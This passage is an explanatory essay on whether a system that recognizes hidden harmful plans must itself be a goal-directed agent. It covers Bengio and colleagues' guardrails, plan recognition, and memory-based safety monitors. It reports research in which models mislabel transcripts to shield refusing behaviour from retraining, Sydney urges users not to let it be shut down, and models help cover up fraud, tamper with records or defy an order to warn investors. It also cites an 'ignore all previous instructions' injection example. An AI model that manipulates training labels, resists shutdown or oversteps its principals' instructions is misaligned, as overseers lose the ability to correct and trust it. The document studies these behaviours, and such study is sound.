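Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which is safer because it can transmit very little information. A recognizer that can only output "flag" or "pass" transmits one bit per answer, and one that gives a probability to the nearest percent transmits fewer than seven. That leaves little room to manipulate anyone in a single answer, though a monitor that reads millions of conversations sends a lot of bits in total.

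### The pressure to build agents

Suppose that a safe tool is possible. Gwern argues that people will build agents anyway, because agents are worth more and learn better.

The economic argument is that people who check a tool's output slow it down. If human review takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake that their program could exploit. He also says that customers want to get to their destination and that directions are a poor substitute.

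This argument is weaker for a recognizer. A monitor can block a message without anyone reviewing it, so it is already as fast as an agent would be. The customer wants a correct verdict from it. There is some pressure to give it more to do, such as closing accounts or calling the police, but a company can link those actions to the verdict without changing how the recognizer reaches it.

The learning argument is a more direct challenge, because a system that chooses its own data can learn from much less. For example, to find a cutoff on a scale to within 1%, a learner needs about 100 random examples, but only about seven if it can pick each one to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict human moves and reached roughly professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions human players had never reached.

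Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, provided they have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can. This shows at most that the best agent will be as capable as the best tool. A tool might still do a particular job well enough, and an agent that could limit itself to giving advice might not do so.

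Gwern also defines action broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A recognizer that concentrates more on the question about the neighbor's schedule is acting in this sense, but it isn't choosing an output for its effects on the world. If these internal choices are what make agents smarter, a predictor can get most of the benefit without becoming an agent by the working definition. The benefits of gathering new evidence are harder to get that way.

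The economic argument predicts what companies will build, not whether training tends to turn recognizers into agents. The learning argument does concern engineering, because it implies that systems that can't act will perform worse. Neither argument is about whether recognizing a hidden harmful plan requires a goal-directed agent.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the main case that superintelligence could take a form other than a single agent. He observed that studies of superintelligence usually assume a single rational agent with a utility function, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He proposed instead a large collection of AI services, each of which does a particular job. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* says Drexler asks what happens if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better. It gives the example of Google Translate, which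 would have no obvious reason to do anything but translate, however good it became. Gwern reads Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

A recognizer would fit easily into Drexler's picture, since detecting harmful plans is a well-defined service. But a collection of services can pursue a goal even if no single service does. If one service finds suspicious users, another forecasts what they will do, and a third decides how to stop them, we would have to ask whether the whole collection pursues a goal, just as we did with the predictor and its scaffold.

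### How the prediction fared

Karnofsky claimed that a general tool was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work.

Four years later, he had lost much of his confidence. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had come to take the risks from advanced AI much more seriously. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, which undermined his original argument that programmers could separate calculating from executing. He didn't give up on tools altogether. He had expected AI researchers to have good replies to the Singularity Institute, perhaps based on the difference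 between tools and agents. He found that they didn't, and this changed his mind more than the technical arguments did.

Language models then revived interest in the prediction. In April 2023, West (2023) asked readers of another forum who had been right, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". He had expected that so much general ability would require agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed, pointing out that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the default path clearly led to agents and that avoiding them would take coordination. He said he would admit to being very wrong if, in five years, the best systems were still basically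 autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people, unless the reason was that people had coordinated to slow things down.

Those five years end in 2028, but his prediction already looks likely to hold. Companies now routinely run language models in loops that let them use tools, check the results and continue. The AI forecaster that sent out three subagents to research colds is one example, and Pramod and colleagues test for hidden plans in assistants that can send emails. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the same question, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was turning out to be the better one. That judgment was reasonable at the time, and the spread of these agents has made it easier to defend in 2026.

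Models learned to discuss burglary, law and people's motives mostly by predicting text, before companies turned them into agents. This order matters for recognizers because it is evidence against the strong claim that general understanding has to come from pursuing goals in the world. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people with goals wrote the text, and a model that predicts it may imitate their goals along with their knowledge. Gwern says he thought the danger of a tool's internal planning was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

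Most people who defend non-agentic AI today don't expect it to arrive by default. LawZero, for example, is trying to build its Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that companies are making. Its researchers can't rely on a programmer writing "display" instead of "execute", since a trained network has no such line of code to change. Their case depends on what the training rewards. Critics doubt that this is enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for instance, expects training for powerful prediction to produce internal machinery that steers toward outcomes. The 2012 exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky couldn't settle that disagreement, because they were mostly discussing programs that people would design by hand.

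## Does refusing because of forecast harm make a system consequentialist?

A forecast alone doesn't determine what an assistant should do. Suppose our user has asked about the neighbor's schedule, alarms and silver, so there is a 37.5% chance he is planning a burglary. He then asks what alarm companies do when nobody picks up the phone. The recognizer forecasts a 10% chance of a burglary if the assistant answers and a 12% chance if it refuses. Both are well below 37.5% because many people who plan a burglary never go through with it. Refusing is slightly more dangerous because the user would turn to a less careful source, such as a forum whose members would also tell him how to get past the lock.

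An assistant could use these numbers in several ways. Under a *participation rule*, it refuses whenever the chance of a harmful aim is above 30%, so it refuses this user. Under an *outcome rule*, it gives whichever response makes a burglary less likely, so it answers him. A *long-run optimizer* would choose its whole pattern of answers and refusals to prevent as many burglaries as possible. It might answer every question until Thursday so that the user doesn't look for help elsewhere, then refuse the last one an hour before the neighbor leaves for dinner, when the user has no time to find another source.

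Unlike the participation rule, the outcome rule and the long-run optimizer involve consequentialist selection, because they compare what each response would cause. If the chance of a burglary after a refusal were 5% instead of 12%, an assistant following the outcome rule would switch from answering to refusing, while one following the participation rule would refuse in both cases. So we can't conclude from a single refusal that a system is consequentialist, even if it forecast harm just before refusing. We would need a test like Kenton and colleagues', which changes the effects of refusing.

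An assistant following the participation rule still has to do some forecasting, because under a sensible version of the rule it would refuse only if its answer would be useful to the plan. To judge that, it needs to know how burglaries work, but it doesn't need to compare what would happen if it answered with what would happen if it refused.

A developer might choose the participation rule because it expects the rule to prevent more burglaries than case-by-case comparisons would. In that case, the developer, not the assistant, would be reasoning about consequences.

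### What the guardrail compares

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is closer to the outcome rule. It asks the predictor how likely a harmful event is if the system releases an answer and how likely it is if the system withholds one. It then calculates

Δ = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld),

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold that people have set.

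For our user, the log-odds of a burglary are −2.20 if the assistant answers and −1.99 if it refuses, so Δ is about −0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would withhold only answers that raised those odds by about a tenth or more. It therefore allows the answer, as it would at any threshold above zero.

The guardrail and the outcome rule agree here, but not always. If answering raised the chance of a burglary from 50% to 52%, Δ would be 0.08, so the guardrail would release the answer and the outcome rule would withhold it. If answering raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, Δ would be 0.69 and the guardrail would withhold the answer, though the added risk is 200 times smaller than in the first case. The guardrail limits how much each answer multiplies the odds of harm, which is different from minimizing the number of burglaries.

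It also limits each answer separately. If seven answers each add 0.09 to the log-odds, all seven pass, but together they nearly double the odds. This is a serious weakness against hidden plans, because a user who splits a plan into pieces is asking for small contributions like these. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could add up. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, and leave some ways of managing it over time to future work.

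Their analysis also excludes cases like our example, because it assumes that withholding is the cautious option. They say the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding carries its own risk. Developers could reasonably decide that an assistant shouldn't help a suspected burglar just because a forum would help him more.

Bengio and colleagues describe the predictor with its guardrail as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They say the predictor itself can still have no goals, because the guardrail belongs to the scaffold. The example supports this. A programmer could replace the guardrail with the participation rule by editing the scaffold, and the predictor would still output 10%, 12% and 37.5%. If the programmer changed the event from "a burglary happens" to "the user cancels his subscription", the same code would withhold answers that might lose customers. The goal therefore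 comes from the chosen event, the comparison and the threshold, which are all outside the predictor.

However, the user interacts with the predictor and scaffold as one system, and that system selects its outputs by comparing outcomes. It is consequentialist only to a limited extent, because it considers one answer at a time and doesn't plan its refusals in advance.

### Steering with yes and no

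A system that can only answer or refuse could still steer a user a long way, just as one player in the children's game of hot and cold can guide another to any spot in a room using two words. For example, an assistant that answers questions on one subject and refuses them on another could lead a user toward the first. Over 20 requests, it could produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns of answers and refusals. Most of them would probably make little difference to what the user does, but some might get him to give up the burglary, and others might get him to depend on the assistant.

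An assistant may be able to steer events without choosing its outputs for that purpose. If it decided each request by flipping a coin, it would have the same million patterns available and would sometimes produce one that stopped a burglary, but only by luck. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the behavioral sign of an aim is reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behavior would almost never reach. For example, if only one pattern in a million persuades a user to move to another town, luck is a poor explanation for user after user moving away.

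Reliability isn't quite enough, because a fixed rule can have reliable side effects. An assistant following the participation rule might drive away nearly every locksmith, since locksmiths ask many of the same questions as burglars. A long-run optimizer might refuse the same locksmiths *in order to* drive them away. Philosophers make a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect of a good result when causing it as a means to that result would be wrong. We could tell the two assistants apart if refusals stopped driving locksmiths away, because only the optimizer would look for another way to get rid of them.

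A predictor can steer outcomes while staying accurate, like the oracle whose published 95% would attract thieves. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. The predictor could guide the number to 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and each published probability would be correct.

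To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues define a kind of predictor that treats mirror-image situations alike. If it pushes the number up at 5, it must push the number down equally hard at −5. A predictor that steers the number toward 10 would push up in both places, so it fails. But a predictor that always pushes the number toward 0 also meets the requirement, which leaves a gap. Bengio and colleagues also say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which they don't analyze.

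*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested whether language models select even a one-word answer for its consequences. The models read 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused, on ethical grounds, an operator's instruction to do work such as maintaining a mass surveillance system or running an experiment designed to distress AI models. They had to label the AI in each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". Since the AI had refused each time, the correct label was always "non-compliant".

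The researchers then changed what they told the models about how the labels would be used. When told that developers would train future models not to behave as in the "non-compliant" transcripts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts instead, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts hadn't changed, so the stated consequence must have affected the labels. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that the AI in the transcript had refused, then gave the false label to protect that behavior.

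A stricter definition of "compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7% in the first version, mainly because the model usually declined to choose a label. Lynch and colleagues also added a "decline to label" option to the original definition. Claude models mostly chose it, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases, depending on the model. These errors are the most convincing evidence of consequentialist selection, because a model that only objected to the task could have declined.

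GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11.1% of the time in the first version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1.1%. This shows that a model can read the transcript and the stated consequence without basing its label on the consequence. So a system limited to answering yes or no can still choose answers for their consequences, but it doesn't have to do so to recognize what happened in a transcript. The results don't show that these two models are less consequentialist in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

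### Taking no part and preventing harm

The participation rule and the outcome rule correspond to an old disagreement in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that consequentialists consider doing harm no worse than allowing it, while their opponents almost universally disagree. The consequentialist view implies that nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians when that would minimize deaths in a war. Those who think doing harm is worse need to explain how much this excuses people who do nothing while millions of children die of malnutrition and measles.

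The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case. George is a chemist who badly needs work, and someone offers him a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, a rival will take it and push the research in more dangerous directions. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on well-being, would say George should take the job, just as the assistant should answer under the outcome rule.

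Williams rejected this way of thinking about the decision. As Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains, he objected to "negative responsibility", the idea that people are responsible for what others do. If George refuses and his rival makes the weapons, the weapons are mainly the rival's doing. Similarly, if the assistant refuses and the user gets help from a forum, Williams's argument suggests that the assistant bears less responsibility for the burglary than if it had helped, and a different kind of responsibility.

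Applying the distinction requires deciding what counts as contributing. One test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. The assistant's answer contributes nothing by this test, because a burglary would be even more likely without it. Another test is whether the answer was among the causes of the harm. If the burglar uses the assistant's answer in the break-in, the assistant helped him, even if he would otherwise have used the forum's. The participation rule relies on this second test. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail relies on the first, since it compares releasing an answer with withholding it and is meant to limit only the harm that its answers add.

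For every 1,000 users like ours, about 120 burglaries would occur if the assistant followed the participation rule and refused to take part, compared with 100 if it answered them all. Refusing may still be acceptable when the difference is small and the forecasts are rough, because an error of two percentage points would reverse the comparison. It would be much harder to defend if it raised the chance of a burglary from 10% to 60%.

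An assistant that follows the participation rule may still be an agent of some kind. George is certainly an agent if he turns down the job on principle. We could restate his principle as a goal, such as "minimize the harm I take part in", and that goal might score high on MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behavior.

But the rule and the goal lead to different choices when taking part once would prevent the assistant from taking part more often later. Suppose the assistant expects that one answer would satisfy the user, but that if it refuses, he will return with five questions so well disguised that it will answer them all. An assistant with the goal of minimizing its participation would answer now, while one with the rule would refuse and judge each later question when it came.

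This difference matters for safety because the goal would give the assistant a reason to manage the user's future behavior, and perhaps to seek more control over it. The rule doesn't, because more control wouldn't make the present refusal any more correct. An assistant that follows the rule responds to what a request is for, which is part of what we mean by acting for reasons. But it isn't a goal-directed agent with respect to burglaries under the working definition, because it doesn't choose its answers to affect how many happen.

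### Do models try to stop the wrongdoing they recognize?

In practice, a model capable enough to recognize a crime may also tend to acquire a drive to stop it. In several studies, researchers gave models evidence of apparent wrongdoing and the means to report it.

SnitchBench, a test that a software developer published in 2025, puts models in a fictional company called Veridian Healthcare that is faking the results of a drug trial. dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion* says the models read four internal documents, each more incriminating than the last, and have tools such as email or a command line. In a version that told them to act boldly, the models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%, according to figures on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Claude Opus 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80%, while o4-mini contacted the government in just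 over a quarter.

These rates are hard to interpret, because a model told to act boldly may just be following instructions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a report on an automated auditing tool, describes an experiment that avoided such instructions. The researchers gave each model an ordinary goal, like "prioritize patient wellbeing", and a routine task at a fictional organization, such as summarizing documents for a meeting. They hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files.

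Given the same kind of evidence, models were much more likely to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they worked autonomously and had been assigned a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing. When they expected to report back to a human user, they usually told only that user. They contacted outside authorities only when the organization's leaders were clearly involved, and otherwise preferred to raise the matter internally.

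Some models also tried to report organizations that had done nothing wrong. In one scenario, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. According to the documents, this was safe, but they also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Models reported such cases less often than real wrongdoing. Anthropic thinks the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a whistleblower.

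A model can also recognize a crime and still help cover it up. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that had instructions to protect a company's profits. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. During early trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote explicitly that it was covering up fraud and violence for the sake of profits, but it neither intervened nor refused.

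In a newer test, Lynch and colleagues had models work on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000 and is understating how much money is left for investors. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario by searching for failures and tested it more on some models than others.

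GPT-5.5's behavior varied widely between runs. In one run, it sent misleading notices to 11 investors and deleted the record of the payment, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notice because the figure was misleading. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and told the company's lawyer. Marcus ordered it to stop, but it warned the investors from his laptop while he was away.

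These studies give little support to the idea that recognizing harm gives a model a drive to intervene. Models sometimes covered up what they recognized as crimes, and sometimes reported conduct they had been told was harmless. The role, the instructions and the available tools seem to matter at least as much as what a model recognizes. But the scenarios were artificial, and the models had already been trained with rewards for certain behavior, so the studies don't show what a model trained only to predict would do.

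Developers also try to separate the two. Lynch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse to help with illegal activity, but also forbid them from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic's rules for Claude similarly favor raising concerns or declining to continue. In effect, both companies want something like the participation rule.

The initiative for reporting can also come from someone other than the model. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes a strictly auditing role for machines, because they aren't built to be aware that what they are doing might be illegal or unethical. A company could set up a system that passes every suspected fraud to a named official, and the decision to report would belong to whoever set it up. It is unclear whether the European Union's legal protections for whistleblowers would cover that person,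 or who would be liable if the machine were wrong.

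## Does a recognizer have to investigate and remember?

When a user has a 37.5% chance of being a burglar, a system that refuses is probably turning away someone honest, and a system that answers may well be helping with a break-in. A system could instead ask what the information is for, but a refusal-only system can't do this because it can only answer or refuse.

Suppose 50% of burglars and 95% of honest users would give a satisfying answer. Among 1,000 users like this one, 375 are burglars and 625 are honest. About 188 burglars and 594 honest users give a satisfying answer, so the probability that someone who gives one is a burglar falls to 24%. About 188 burglars and 31 honest users don't, so the probability that someone who doesn't is a burglar rises to 86%.

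This assumes that burglars seldom give a convincing excuse. If 95% of them learned to say they were writing a crime novel, that answer would leave the probability at 37.5%.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much it improves a decision on average. Suppose again that helping a burglar is twice as bad as refusing an honest user, so the system refuses anyone whose probability of being a burglar is above one third. Without the question, it refuses all 1,000 users, including 625 honest ones. With the question, it refuses only 31 honest users but helps 188 burglars, which is as bad as 375 more wrongful refusals. The total harm, measured in wrongful refusals, falls from 625 to 406, so the question is worth asking if users find it less than about a fifth as bad as a refusal. Only honest users benefit, because the system would have refused every burglar without the question.

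If helping a burglar were four times as bad as refusing an honest user, the threshold for refusing would be 20%. The system would then refuse at both 24% and 86%, so asking the question would not help it decide, even though the answer would still be evidence.

To choose the best question, a system has to predict the possible answers to each candidate, work out what it would conclude from them, and compare the results. This is a small planning problem, because the system is searching its possible actions for the one with the best expected result. The problem grows quickly if the system plans several questions ahead. With ten questions to choose from and two kinds of answer to each, there are 5,760 possible conversations of three different questions.

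Language models are bad at investigating without help. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that the best frontier model with a published score got only 40% on a puzzle that involves working out a device's hidden circuits by querying it. The researchers wrote a small program that updates its estimates after every answer and picks the query expected to be most informative. They then trained a language model to imitate the program, and it scored 97.4%. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) also chooses questions by how informative the answers are expected to be, and this worked much better at 20 Questions than simply prompting a model to ask good questions. *CA-BED* (2026) extends the approach to planning over several turns.

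A system can also ask useful questions without planning them. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that post on a social network for bots while hiding aims such as advertising a product or extracting passwords. Its moderator asks up to three questions from a fixed set and stops early if it is confident enough. After each answer, a language model considers five possible aims, one of them innocent, and estimates how likely an agent with each aim would be to give that answer. These estimates play the same role as our 50% and 95%.

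The moderator beat an AI judge that read answers to the same questions, so some of its advantage came from how it interpreted the answers. But the moderator can only choose among the five aims on its list, so it would assign a new kind of scheme to whichever aim fits best.

Telling a model to ask questions isn't enough by itself. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models various instructions, including one to ask for clarification when a user's intent was unclear. That instruction didn't make the models' refusals any better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones. However, the scoring counted a question as a failure to refuse, and nobody answered the models' questions, so the models never got the information that a user's answer would have provided.

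### Choosing where to look

Most plan-recognition methods work with whatever observations they are given. In active goal recognition, the observer also decides what to observe. In *Active Goal Recognition* (2020), Shvo and McIlraith give the example of a terrorist trying to leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police can block only one route, but they have a drone. They can best use it to check a place that the terrorist must pass on the way to the airport but not on the way to either station.

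Shvo and McIlraith's program finds such places by listing the landmarks for each goal, which here are facts rather than actions. It picks a landmark shared by the fewest goals, then uses an ordinary planning program to work out how to check it. The observer's own goal is to *know* which goal the actor is pursuing.

They compared active and passive observers on seven kinds of problem, and the active one identified the right goal earlier in all of them. When the actor was attacking computer servers, for example, the active observer settled on the right goal with an average of 79% of the regular observations still to come, compared with 66% for the passive one. If the regular observations stopped partway through, the passive observer could not narrow several possible goals down to one, while the active one eventually found the right goal. These results somewhat favor the active observer, because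 they ignore the time needed for actions like flying a drone across a city. Amato and Baisero (2019), whose paper is also called *Active Goal Recognition*, treat looking as competing with the observer's other tasks.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) tested observers that could see only a small area of a grid and had to move to follow an actor. In the hardest setting, an observer that moved at random identified the actor's goal in 12% of trials, and one that searched for the actor and then followed it did so in 16%. An observer that tracked where the actor might be and always moved toward the most likely position succeeded in 60%. One that used the same estimates but searched ahead for the best sequence of moves succeeded in only 30%, apparently because it couldn't search far enough. In the easiest settings, searching ahead did as well or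 slightly better. The choice of what to observe therefore matters a great deal, but a simple rule can sometimes choose better than a planner.

Shvo and McIlraith also found that an observer seeking certainty may interfere with the actor. They let the observer take actions that would make some of the actor's goals impossible, such as changing locks, stealing keys and shutting down servers, and counted these as ways of ruling a goal out. The planner chose these actions over looking, because looking might reveal nothing while stealing a key was certain to work. A recognizer could do something similar by telling our user that the police are watching the house. It could then be more confident that there would be no burglary, but only because it had prevented one.

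Shvo and McIlraith solved this problem by removing every action that could affect a landmark. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by assuming that the actor is unaware of the observer and unaffected by it. Neither solution quite works for a clarifying question, because a burglar who is asked "what is this for?" learns that he is under suspicion. He may then give up, invent a better story, or go elsewhere.

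### What memory adds

Suppose our user asks his three questions in separate conversations. A system that forgets each conversation starts from 1 in 10,000 every time, so its estimate never goes above 0.3%. It needs to remember the earlier questions to reach 37.5%.

*NEXUS* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant with tools that reads a sensitive file, summarizes it, and then sends the contents to an outside address. A monitor that judged each step separately missed every critical step in a set of such sessions. When the researchers let it keep a list of exposed information and a count of unsafe attempts, it caught them all. The monitor's rules closely match the kinds of attack in the test, so it would probably do worse on other kinds. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary conversations.

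OpenAI already uses a limited form of memory across conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, the company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they probably wouldn't help detect our burglar. In OpenAI's internal tests of risks that emerged over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't report the rates before and after, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

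Storing facts is better than storing verdicts. A system that remembered only "37.5%" could not properly revise the figure if the user mentioned that someone had burgled his home last month. It would need the three questions themselves to recognize that they are just what a burglary victim would ask.

Stored records can also cause harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies assistants whose memories of earlier work lead them to break safety rules. But an assistant has to retrieve a memory before acting on it, so a monitor can check for danger at that point, before the assistant responds.

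A record like "the user asked about alarms on Monday" is evidence about what the user is planning, while a persistent goal like "keep this user from robbing the neighbor" directs what the system does. We could distinguish a system that only uses records from one pursuing such a goal by deleting the record. The first would lower its estimate that the user is planning a robbery and carry on, while the second would have a reason to keep a copy. But a note can also contain an instruction, such as "keep him talking until Thursday", and a system that wrote itself such notes and followed them could pursue a goal for weeks.

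This matters for LawZero's design, in which the predictor keeps no state between queries. Bengio and colleagues say this makes it harder for the predictor to carry out any strategy that requires continuity. A scaffold that stores the predictor's outputs and shows them to it later would remove some of that protection. Limiting the stored notes to dated facts about what users said would preserve most of it.

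### Choosing what to think about

Yudkowsky's argument that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think is strongest for a system with limited computing power. Three questions about a neighbor, alarms and silver have endless possible explanations, and no system can consider them all, so it has to choose which to work through. A sensible way to choose is to treat each line of thought like a clarifying question, worth pursuing if it might change the decision and doesn't take too long.

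In Bengio and colleagues' design, a component called the Explainer makes some of these choices. It is trained to propose statements that may be relevant to a query, such as "the user was burgled last month". The predictor then estimates how likely these statements are and uses them to improve its answer.

The system does pick thoughts for their results, but the result it selects for is a better estimate rather than an event in the world. If refusals stopped preventing burglaries, training an Explainer only for accuracy would still favor the same statements.

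It would be more worrying if a system chose what to consider based on how it would affect the verdict. In our earlier example, the estimate was 37.5% if the recognizer overlooked burglary victims and 8% if it took them into account. With a threshold of one third, a system that favored refusing could reach a refusal without any arithmetic errors by never considering the victims.

Bengio and colleagues hope to catch hidden aims by having the Explainer state its reasoning in ordinary language so that people can audit it. That should help, though auditors will usually notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the system might have beliefs it can't put into words.

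### Who does the investigating?

Bengio and colleagues leave the investigating to the scaffold, so the predictor only has to estimate probabilities. For our user, the scaffold might contain a list of ten questions. For each question, it would get two estimates from the predictor: how likely a burglar is to give a satisfying answer, and how likely an honest user is. It would then calculate which question is most useful and send it. The predictor would supply only these twenty probabilities, and it would supply the same ones to a burglar who wanted to know which question to prepare for. If the user replied that he was writing a novel, the scaffold would record that he *said* so, and the predictor could still conclude that he was lying.

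They also let the system use a tool only to make its answer to the current query more accurate, and the result may reach the predictor only as information. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its training should reward accuracy rather than effects on the world. Under these rules, the system could look up recent burglaries on the neighbor's street but could not phone the neighbor with a warning.

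The scaffold and predictor together are an agent by the working definition, because the system chooses its question for the result it expects. Bengio and colleagues allow for this but don't claim to show that such an agent would be safe.

Even so, it matters whether the goal is written in code or held in a trained network's weights. Shvo and McIlraith's planner had an explicit goal and a readable list of actions, and it still chose to shut down servers, so writing a goal in plain code doesn't make it safe. But because the actions were on a list, the researchers could see what had gone wrong and delete the ones that caused it. If the same goal had been in a network's weights, they would have had no list to edit.

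This advantage shrinks as the scaffold grows. A person can check ten questions by hand, but not every plan that a scaffold with hundreds of tools might produce over several months.

Companies may also prefer to train a network to do the scaffold's job. The language model that scored 97.4% on the circuit puzzle had learned to choose its own queries by imitating a readable program, but nobody can read the model's weights in the same way. Gwern argues that systems learn better by acting, which suggests going further and training the questioner on its conversations with real users. Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor itself on the effects of its outputs in this way.

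## Can a system be trained to predict harm without acquiring goals?

The most developed argument that a system can be trained to predict harm without acquiring goals is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, attributes the design's safety to training data that separate what people claimed from what is true, and to training that never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers.

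### Claims and facts

An ordinary language model may imitate the goals of the people who wrote its training text. If a burglar boasts online that nobody checks side doors, the model learns to write similar boasts. LawZero wants its predictor to infer why the burglar wrote it.

An automated process called contextualization therefore rewrites each record before training. It treats direct measurements, proven statements and program outputs as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues would replace "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", which can be true even if Newton had no apple.

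The predictor still has to estimate the truth about the apple. Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the predictor is designed to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation for the claim. X is then a latent variable, meaning that its value is not given in the data and the predictor has to estimate it.

Suppose three locksmiths write that an alarm waits 30 seconds before it sounds. If each reached this claim independently and is ten times as likely to write it when it is true as when it is false, the three posts multiply the odds that it is true by 1,000. But if all three copied the claim from one website, their posts give little more evidence than one post would. The records include who spoke, where and when, which helps the predictor tell these cases apart.

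The rewriting should also make some attacks less effective. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system would treat the message "ignore all previous instructions" as the fact that somebody wrote those words, so it would have no reason to obey them. Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection, because an attacker could target the rewriting.

So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what the rewritten data must look like, but they haven't provided a program that produces them.

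A system that has to recognize hidden plans faces a further difficulty, because it would learn about people like burglars almost entirely from claims. A police report of a burglary is by default a communication act, a record of what someone said, and no instrument measures what a user intends. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor's grasp of factual statements to carry over from subjects like science to subjects like burglary, partly because the same words express both a claim and the fact it describes. They say this assumption needs testing, and a system for recognizing hidden plans would depend on it heavily.

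### What the predictor should report

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what someone should believe after starting with certain assumptions and taking all the data into account. These assumptions, called the prior, give some weight to every possible causal model and more weight to simpler ones. Each model then gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the data.

For example, suppose one theory is that knowing an alarm's delay doesn't help burglars, and another is that it does. The first is simpler, so it starts with 80% of the weight and the second with 20%. If the data are 12 times as likely under the second theory as under the first, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the second, which then has 75% of the weight. Suppose the chance of a burglary if the assistant reveals the delay is 12% under the second theory and 4% under the first. The posterior prediction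 is the weighted average, 10%.

Nobody could do this for every possible theory, so LawZero would train a neural network to approximate the result. The network's loss, a measure of its error, must be zero only when every answer matches the posterior. "Honest" in the paper's title means reporting the posterior rather than a number chosen for some purpose, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

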